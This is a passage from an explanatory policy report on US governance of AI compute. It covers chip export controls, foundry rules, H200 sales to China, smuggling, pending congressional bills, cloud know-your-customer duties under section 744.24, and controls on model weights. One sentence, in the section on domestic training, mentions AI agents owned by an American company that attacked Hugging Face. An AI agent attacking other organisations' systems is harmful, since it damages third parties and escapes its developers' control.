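4. It checks who owns the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever the chips go. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also applies this to chips that someone else buys on such a company's behalf.
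5. It asks what the buyer will do with the chips, and in particular whether the data centre will serve Chinese customers.
6. If a licence is necessary, BIS reviews the application. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review the outcome is open.

A Chinese buyer is likely to fail at step 6, and a Brazilian buyer has to wait for a decision. A German bank would normally need no licence. For a few months in 2025 it looked as if the bank might need one, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration never enforced that system, and BIS formally abolished it in November 2026.

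The controls therefore depend on a builder's nationality and the risk that it will pass chips on to China, not on whether it can train a powerful model safely. If the German bank trained a model that broke into other companies' systems, export law would not stop it from ordering more chips.

### Foundries and chip designers

A builder that cannot buy finished chips might design its own and order them from a foundry, which then has to work out whether the chip falls under the controls. BIS's January 2025 rule explains why this is difficult. The customer's contract may forbid the foundry to study the design, and the design files do not reliably show how fast the finished product will be. The customer may also send the processors to a separate packaging company, which can combine them into something much more powerful.

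Before the rule, one warning sign was a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits, and that customers were lying about performance and ordering through shell companies. In a prominent earlier example, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B in October 2024 and found a processor made by TSMC, which is not allowed to supply Huawei.

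The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. A foundry has to presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. It could overcome this presumption in three ways:

- BIS had vetted the designer and put it on a list of "approved" designers.
- The designer counted as "authorised" because it met set criteria, including where it has its headquarters.
- A trusted manufacturer or packaging company attested that the finished chip stayed within the limits.

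In November 2026, BIS largely closed the third way for designers linked to China, the other countries already subject to licence requirements, or the five newly added countries. According to the National Law Review (2026), such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised itself. A new provision also requires a licence for controlled advanced chips made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised, whatever the destination. Foundries must check where the designer and its ultimate parent are located, so a Chinese-owned designer can no longer avoid the restrictions by using a Singapore office.

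The change also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had given designers more time to seek approval, postponing a deadline to 31 December.

This rule gives the United States leverage over chip designers that it lacks over their finished models. If TSMC refuses an order, a designer has few other foundries that could make its chips. But the check concerns who designed the chip and how fast it is, so Google, for example, can have its processors made and train any model on them without telling the foundry what the model is for.

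### Memory and chipmaking machines

A builder that wanted to control its whole supply chain would have to make its own processors and memory, but export controls also cover what chip factories need. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to cover some machines made outside the United States.

Lithography machines are the most important chipmaking tools. They project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best machines of the previous generation use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. A factory without EUV can still draw fine lines by splitting a pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another, but each extra pass takes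 machine time and adds a chance of error.

The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and widened the restrictions to top-end DUV machines in 2023. China knew in advance which machines it would soon be unable to buy, so it stocked up on them. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

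A data centre can run for years with little help from its chip vendor, but a lithography machine needs regular maintenance and spare parts. ASML therefore keeps some leverage over chip factories long after it delivers their machines. A government that wants to use this leverage has to restrict servicing as well as sales.

### The rise and fall of H200 sales

The clearest test of licensing came in 2026, when the United States relaxed its policy for one class of chips. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It moved applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The MI325X,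 with a TPP of 20,919, is just under the first limit.

The exporter could ship a chip to China and Macau only if those shipments did not exceed 50% of what it had shipped to customers in the United States, and American orders had priority. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States. The Chinese customer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the chips also incurred a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

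None of these conditions limited what the customer could train for itself. The rules on location were also odd. A Chinese company could apply for H200s for a data centre in China, but BIS would normally refuse the same company if it wanted to install them in another country, where American officials would have had a better chance of inspecting them.

China limited the trade more than the United States did. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to steer its companies towards domestic chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would be enough for almost nineteen clusters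 like the one in the worked example. A company with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Sales of the whole licensed product line were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia gave no reason, but it was under heavy pressure at home over its Chinese business. The January policy remains in force, so another company could still apply, and Nvidia could resume shipments.

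### Smuggling and other ways around the controls

Licensing statistics leave out chips that reach China without a licence. In several cases, American prosecutors have accused people of sending Nvidia chips to China through intermediaries, often with false paperwork. These cases show that smuggling happens but are a poor guide to its scale, because nobody knows how many shipments customs officers miss.

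*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major buyer of Nvidia chips, helped supply restricted chips to China.

The Blackwell fingerprints are also consistent with earlier claims by US officials and journalists that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained on such chips. But even if the fingerprints are genuine, they cannot show how a developer got access to the chips. Until November 2026, many companies believed that a Chinese developer could legally rent Blackwell chips in another country, and BIS had not clearly contradicted them. The study is better evidence that leading Chinese developers still want American hardware than of smuggling.

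### What Chinese factories can make

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses its DUV machines to make processors such as the Ascend 950. Hindustan Times puts the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC therefore has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of usable chips, and each wafer already takes longer because of the repeated printing. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

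Even so, the quantities are large enough to matter. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, would have an aggregate TPP of about 1.28 billion, two and a half times the figure for the worked example. If DeepSeek used all the chips for training at the same 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

Both conditions are hard to meet, because training demands more of the network and software than running finished models does. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory could also delay the project.

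Huawei has shown that it can train a large model on its own chips. In 2025, it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the formula 6 × P × D, this took about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute in the worked example. But Pangu Ultra was not among the world's best models, and there is little public evidence of a frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

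American builders are moving further ahead. Musk has announced 440,000 Vera Rubin chips, which will be faster than B200s. Even if each had only the B200's TPP, their total TPP would be about 15.8 billion, more than twelve times that of DeepSeek's planned site. Export controls have made it slower and more expensive for Chinese companies to keep up, but they have not kept China below any particular amount of training compute.

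### Do the controls bind, or do they speed up self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls can point to low yields, the memory shortage and the continued demand for Nvidia chips. When BIS issued its November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. On this view, the controls need not last forever to be useful, because a delay of a few years matters when models improve from month to month.

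Critics reply that every ban creates customers for Chinese suppliers. Hindustan Times cites a Bernstein estimate that local firms' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Foreign toolmakers also lose Chinese revenue, which they use to pay for the research that keeps them ahead. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argued when lobbying for H200 sales that Chinese rivals will take the country's chip market if American companies stay out. Sastry and colleagues had listed this kind of decoupling among the risks of governing AI through hardware.

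The H200 episode weakens Huang's argument. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing blocked many of the imports because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. China was evidently pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not the chips were for sale, so renewed sales might do little to stop it. The argument is stronger for chipmaking machines, because Chinese factories bought ASML's tools eagerly for as long as they could. A toolmaker with no foreign competition in its home market gets orders and experience it would not otherwise have had.

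The two views also concern different periods. The controls clearly restrict what Chinese builders can do in 2026, and they probably also help Chinese suppliers who will matter in the 2030s. The net effect depends on how hard each input is to replace. Chinese designers can already offer a substitute for the H200 with about half its TPP, but nobody in China has a commercial substitute for EUV machines. Controls on machines are therefore more likely to last than controls on finished chips.

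A further drawback, for anyone who wants to govern AI rather than just delay a rival, is that a Chinese company supplied entirely by domestic firms has no reason to accept American conditions. Companies that buy American chips have to accept some, such as screening their remote users. If China succeeds in making its own machines and memory, none of the measures described so far will reach its builders, and only Chinese law or an international agreement could still bind them.

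### The bills before Congress

Until now, the executive branch has set most of this policy and has changed it often. Congress is about to write part of it into law. The bills had stalled for more than a year, but the mood in Congress changed in November.

In early December 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed. The final text was not yet public. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it, before the three bills become law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one has a good chance of becoming law.

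The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses to license these chips, but the bill would make that practice law, so a president who changed his mind, as Trump did over the H200, would need Congress to agree. The bill also contains provisions on remote access. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the version introduced in the House would instead have given Congress 30 days to block individual licences. It is not yet clear whether the final text will include that power.

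The MATCH Act would go well beyond current policy on chipmaking machines. It would cover most of the DUV machines that China can still buy. The United States would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which would have eight months to adopt matching rules. After that, the administration would have to apply American controls to their companies directly.

An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines already in China. Negotiators have softened this, so companies would need American permission instead. The change matters a great deal to factories with hundreds of installed machines. A lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times warns that a complete ban would backfire, because a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

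The Act would also affect products that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs DUV machines to expand production. The same machines make older memory chips, which are already scarce and expensive. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

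### Training on American soil

All of these rules apply only to exports or to transfers outside the United States. A company that buys chips from Nvidia, installs them in Texas and trains a model there has not exported anything. The "in-country" transfers mentioned in the export regulations are transfers within a foreign country, according to the National Law Review. No export licence limits how many chips xAI may install in the United States. If Terafab works as Musk plans, the chips will not even cross a border between the factory and the data centre.

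A US-headquartered company needs no licence to receive advanced chips in Malaysia, but the exporter has to send BIS a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity and the end user. No such report is required if the company installs the same chips in Texas. BIS may therefore know more about an American company's hardware in Malaysia than about its hardware in the United States.

To close this gap, Congress could require a licence to install more than a certain amount of aggregate TPP, or it could require companies only to report their holdings. Either would need a new law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS bases its rules, gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and transfers abroad.

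The best argument for a domestic rule is that the risks of a powerful model do not depend on who owns it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to an American company. A builder that never sells its model does not have to tell anyone about it, but it has to acquire the chips before it can start. With registration, a regulator would know who could train a frontier model in the coming year. Registration would also cost little, since chip sellers already calculate TPP and check who owns their customers when they export.

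Requiring a licence to own chips is harder to defend than export controls. Export controls aim to keep a technology from a rival, and a government needs different reasons to keep a lawful product from its own companies. A developer's chips are also evidence only of what it could do. The same cluster can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a licence to own it would not control either use very precisely. Licensing would also delay American developers while their competitors elsewhere carried on, and some might move their training to a country where they need no export licence.

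Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over computing power can threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power. The Anthropic case provides some support for this warning, because a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The government did so mainly through its role as a customer. An agency that could also refuse the company chips could punish it much more severely.

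Reporting avoids most of these difficulties, particularly if it applies only to very large holdings. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such schemes. Congress might set the limit at 100 million TPP, or about 6,300 H100s. A builder just below that limit would need about fifteen months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule would have to cover chips already installed as well as new purchases, or it would miss the companies that have the most. It would also have to count linked sites together, since a builder could otherwise divide its chips among several data centres and report none of them.

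## Controls on rented computing power

A builder that rents its chips depends on a cloud company throughout training, but American export law made little use of this dependence until November 2026. Before then, the law restricted who could buy advanced chips and left unclear who could rent them.

### What a cloud company can do and see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe four ways cloud companies could help AI regulators. The companies could protect models and machines against theft, keep records of their customers, verify what customers claim about their work, and enforce rules by cutting off access. Verification is difficult because a cloud company knows much more about the machines it rents out than about what runs on them.

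A cloud provider already knows, for billing, who pays, which chips the customer uses, how many and for how long. It also measures electricity use and network traffic. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady level while they constantly exchange data. During inference, when a customer runs a finished model for its users, the load rises and falls with demand and the chips work in smaller groups. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can often use such data to tell training from inference and to estimate roughly how much compute a customer has used, without reading the customer's files.

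In the worked example, the cloud company would know that its customer had 32,000 H100s for 90 days. At peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, which sets an upper limit on the size of the run. The run actually used 10^26 FLOP, but to work that out the company would have to estimate the chips' utilisation from power and network readings.

A cloud company normally cannot see a customer's training data, source code or weights. Customers encrypt them, and many would not rent from a company that insisted on looking. It therefore cannot tell whether a training run will produce a model that is good at summarising contracts or at breaking into computers. A customer can also divide its work among several clouds, as Thomson Reuters did for ordinary commercial reasons, so that no single company sees all of it.

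*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes applying banking rules to American cloud companies. Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transfers. Cloud companies would do the same for customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, and the government would adjust that amount over time so that ordinary customers stayed below it. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over chip controls, because a government can limit how much computing power a customer rents and can later suspend access.

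### The earlier American plan

The Biden administration tried to introduce controls of this kind. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report any foreign customer that trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that required both these reports and identity checks on foreign customers, including those who bought through foreign resellers.

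President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This removed the legal basis for the reporting duty. The identity checks rested on an older order that Trump had signed at the end of his first term, so they could in principle have gone ahead alone. Neither part would have covered an American company that rented chips from an American cloud provider.

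BIS then turned to export law, issuing a policy statement in May 2025 about cloud companies that train models for businesses headquartered in China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency called supplying such cloud companies a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller who sees a red flag must make enquiries, but an ordinary commercial rental could still go ahead.

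By then the rental business was already large. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

### How section 744.24 works

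The November rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, as BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) explains. BIS published the rule in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. As an "interim final rule", it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

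The rule's main addition to the export regulations is section 744.24. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

Suppose an operator in Japan wants to buy 2,000 H100s and rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

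1. The chip seller asks the operator for the results of its checks on its own customers. The seller has to keep this information and be able to give it to BIS.
2. The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership and control. The Singapore subsidiary is covered because its ultimate parent is in China. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to keep companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.
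3. The seller adds up the TPP available to covered companies: 800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million, which is over the limit. The operator could not get below it by putting 400 chips in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka if the two sites shared their workloads. Such "linked data centres" count as one, even if the link is purely digital.
4. The seller applies for a licence. BIS reviews each application case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

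If the operator refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller then needs a licence to ship unless it resolves the doubt. A seller that delivers without a licence must also warn the operator that it will need permission to switch to a restricted use later.

Such a change could happen if the operator planned to rent all 2,000 chips to Japanese universities but found a Chinese customer a year later. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS would treat the new rental as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips stay where they are. The operator would need a licence even if another company had imported the chips. Operators headquartered in the United States are not exempt, which matters in Malaysia, where Patel thought some of Microsoft's and Oracle's capacity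 was probably for ByteDance.

A Chinese company might instead pay a Japanese software firm to rent the chips and train a model for it. Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers a customer that merely provides models to a covered company, so the operator may have to ask its customers who their own customers are. This will be much harder to check than ownership, because company registers do not list a customer's sales contracts.

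One exclusion covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A video app can use rented chips to decide which clip a user sees next, if it uses them only for this and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. But the same chips can train a language model once the customer loads different software. Since a cloud company normally cannot read its customer's code, it would have to rely on the customer's word and on patterns of use. Recommender systems also need training, so those patterns may not show which kind of system the customer is training.

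Data centres that already provided this much computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that data centres without a licence face restrictions on future exports to them. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the existing rentals would violate.

BIS also claims that an older control already covered many of these rentals. Since 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence for advanced chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads this to include a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. The test depends on the customer's share, so a site with 400 H100s that rents 300 of them to one Chinese company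 could need a licence even though it is far below 12 million TPP.

### What 12 million TPP can train

National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 B200s. The amount of training this allows follows from the definition of TPP:

1. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second.
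2. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second in practice.
3. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so they perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

This is just under 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. The cluster in the worked example has about 42 times the TPP that a data centre may provide to Chinese customers without a licence.

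The result depends on the precision. Some developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. If the whole run used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months.

WilmerHale calls the threshold of 12 million TPP notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP, each year without a licence. Still, a skilled team can do a lot with 12 million TPP. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × P × D, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips totalling just under the threshold could perform that many operations in about four months at 16-bit precision.

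The threshold is also not a measure of training compute, because it is based on the chips available at one time, regardless of how long the customer keeps them or what it does with them. Thomson Reuters had up to 368 B200s, or about 13.2 million TPP. If it had been a Chinese company renting all of them at one foreign data centre, the operator would have needed a licence even though the model took less than a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP to train.

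A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, giving it 7,000 chips without putting any operator above the threshold. If it connected the sites for a single training run, they might count as linked data centres, but each operator would know only about its own chips. A central register to which every cloud company reported its large customers would reveal the pattern. Section 744.24 creates no such register. The information goes to the chip seller and reaches BIS only if BIS asks for it or someone applies for a licence.

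### Whether BIS may regulate a service

The export regulations cover goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. BIS used to advise that providing computational capacity fell outside them, because the cloud company sends none of these to its customer. Export lawyers widely cited this advice. WilmerHale now questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all parts of the new rule.

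The part that applies to chip sales looks legally safest, because licensing shipments according to their intended use is a familiar kind of export control. BIS has a weaker legal case when the chips are already in Japan and the operator accepts another customer, because a court would have to agree that a chip has been "transferred" even though neither its location nor its owner has changed.

The Remote Access Security Act would largely remove this doubt. The bill would add remote access through cloud services to what the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it is not yet law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had campaigned for it, which suggests the agency once thought it needed the extra authority. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional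 leaders want to attach to the defence bill, also has provisions on remote access, so Congress may still settle part of the question this year.

A new power over remote access could also cover chips inside the United States, which section 744.24 leaves out. Under that section, a Chinese company that can no longer rent a large cluster in Malaysia may still be able to rent one in Texas. This is odd for a national security rule, although American authorities can question an operator in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia.

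### Which builders the rule reaches

Whether section 744.24 applies depends on where a builder has its headquarters, where the chips are and whether someone else operates them.

| Builder | Where it trains | Does section 744.24 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | 1,000 rented H100s in Japan | Yes |
| Chinese company | 1,000 rented H100s in Texas | No, because the chips have not left the United States |
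| Chinese company | Its own data centre in China | No, but other controls apply if it buys American chips |
| German bank | 32,000 rented H100s in Germany | No, because it has no Chinese parent |
| German bank | Its own data centre in Germany | No, and there is no cloud company to check it |

A general know-your-customer law could cover the German bank if it rented the 32,000 chips, and the cloud company would then have to report them. Such a law would not apply to anyone if the bank owned the chips. The chip seller would still ask who the data centre's customers are, but the bank could truthfully say it has none.

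Some builders are also cloud companies. Google, for example, rents computing power to others and trains Gemini in its own data centres. A rule about customers would not require Google to report its own training, however thoroughly it checked those customers. To cover that training, a regulator would have to extend the reporting duty to a cloud company's internal use, and would then be regulating the company as an AI developer rather than as a cloud provider.

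Even when an organisation rents its computing power, the cloud company expected to monitor it has a conflict of interest. The company earns money from that customer, and a very large customer may account for much of its revenue. Banks have the same conflict, which is why governments audit their checks on customers and fine them for failures. BIS can penalise an operator that supplies computing power without a required licence, but it has little influence over one that doesn't need American chips.

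### Whether cloud controls push builders to buy their own chips

A builder that wants to avoid these checks could buy its hardware instead of renting it. The appeal of doing so depends on the price. Thomson Reuters paid less than $450,000 for its three-week final run. If it used all 368 chips throughout, it paid about $2.40 per chip-hour. At that price, renting the 14,000 B200s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $73 million.

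Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. Buying 14,000 of them would cost $420 million to $560 million, before the servers, the building and the electricity. That is six to eight times the rent for a single training run. A builder that wants to train only one model is therefore unlikely to buy chips just to avoid the minor nuisance of an identity check.

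Renting is less attractive for a builder that trains continuously, because at $2.40 an hour its rent would equal the price of a chip after 17 to 23 months of constant use. That gives it a commercial reason to own its hardware whether or not the law requires checks. The organisations most likely to train one frontier model after another are therefore also the most likely to leave the cloud, and they would be the first to fall outside a know-your-customer scheme.

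A company has a much stronger incentive to look elsewhere if it is refused computing power than if it is only checked. A Chinese company that BIS prevents from renting chips abroad cannot simply buy the same chips and install them there, because its foreign subsidiaries also need a licence for advanced chips, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). The company's main remaining option outside the United States is a data centre in China, where Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 and Huawei cannot meet demand. The November rule will therefore slow some Chinese developers down and give them a reason to order more Chinese chips.

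Chinese companies that move their training home will no longer rent from operators who depend on American hardware. BIS could have used that dependence differently, by letting Chinese companies rent abroad if the operators identified and reported large training runs. It still could, because it reviews licence applications case by case and can attach conditions. BIS would learn more about the companies' models but would have to accept that those models would be better, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose of denying the companies computing power.

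Countries that host data centres can ask for different information. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If this duty applies to every large site, it will also cover an organisation that owns its chips and has no customers.

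## Controls on model weights

An organisation that trains a model on chips rented from a cloud company keeps the weights when the contract ends. The weights are the valuable result of the training run, and anyone else who gets a copy can skip the training. A government might want to control weights either to govern the organisation that trained them or to keep them from everyone else.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

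A model with one trillion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary 10-gigabit data-centre connection can send that much in about 27 minutes. The original stays in place, so its owner may not notice the copying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) points out that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world at once.

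Someone with a copy of the weights still needs hardware to run the model, but far less than the developer needed to train it. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can just hold 2 terabytes of weights, and a working system would need about 30. The training run in the worked example took 32,000. Thirty is also far below the 758 H100s at which the November rule on remote access begins to apply. Chip and cloud controls can therefore make it very difficult for a company to train a model but do little to stop it from running a finished one on a small scale.

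Weights are harder to detect than a large cluster of chips, because a file draws no electricity until someone runs it. An export control on weights applies only when the file crosses a border or reaches a new recipient, so an organisation that leaves its weights on its own servers doesn't trigger it.

### The American control of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced the first export control on model weights. It added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the American list of controlled goods and technology. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Exporting them to any country required a licence.

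BIS would normally approve exports to 18 partner countries and refuse them elsewhere. A licence exception removed most of the paperwork for organisations headquartered in the United States or a partner country. Customers abroad could still use a model over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on remote access.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS also reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download, so the threshold for closed models would rise above 10^26 operations once it took more than that to train a model that matched the best open-weight one.

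A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that a foreign developer had trained outside the United States in a data centre with controlled American chips. The rule would have covered the weights of the German bank from the earlier examples if the bank had trained a closed model on its 32,000 H100s, using exactly 10^26 FLOP, and no open-weight model had been as good.

| What the bank does with its weights | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
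|---|---|
| Uses them in its own data centre in Germany | No licence needed |
| Copies them to its Singapore branch | Allowed under the licence exception |
| Gives them to a Brazilian company in Brazil | Licence needed, which BIS would normally refuse |
| Publishes them | No licence needed |

Because the rule exempted open models, the bank could have released the weights to the whole world but could not have given them only to one company in Brazil. This shows how little the rule had to do with the safety of the model itself. The foreign direct product rule was still unusual for a builder that owns its hardware, because it attached a lasting condition to the chips. American law could therefore apply to a model trained years after Nvidia had delivered them.

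### Why BIS never enforced it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. Several technology companies had criticised the limits on chip sales, but Anthropic had supported the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights".

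The announcement was only a press release, so 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the press release counted as a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). Holland & Knight (2026) expected the decision to have little effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* warned in July that BIS could revive the control without notice. Holland & Knight report that the rule of 19 November deleted both 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule, which ended that possibility.

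### The letter to Anthropic

By then, the government had shown that it could restrict a model without 4E091. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before making either model available to any foreign person, including its foreign employees.

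A second letter on 26 June lifted the requirement for a list of trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a passage that also exempts "Anthropic's foreign national employees". Mondaq reported later in July that Fable had returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

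The department published neither letter, and accounts of the legal basis differ. Mondaq cites reports that the department used its controls on military-intelligence uses, but the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) refers to powers over emerging and foundational technologies. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

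The letter went further than 4E091. It restricted remote access as well as copies of the weights, and for two weeks it applied to foreign staff inside the company. The January 2025 rule had exempted employees of companies from the United States and partner countries. Export law can affect purely internal use because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the technology never leaves the building. Such an order would be very disruptive for a laboratory with many foreign researchers.

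The order restricted who could use the model but not what they could use it for, so a team made up entirely of Americans could have continued to use it for anything. The government also has to know that a model exists before it can write to the developer. Anthropic had just released its models to the public, but a company that trained one quietly would have given officials no obvious reason to send a letter.

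BIS has kept a narrower control on weights in its conditions for selling H200s to China. According to Mondaq, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them. This condition can stop a cloud company from passing on a finished model, but it doesn't restrict a company that trains a model for itself, which has no need to transfer the weights.

### Theft

Export licensing does not stop thieves, so protecting weights against theft depends on security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed five security levels, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. They thought no company could reach the highest level soon without help from governments.

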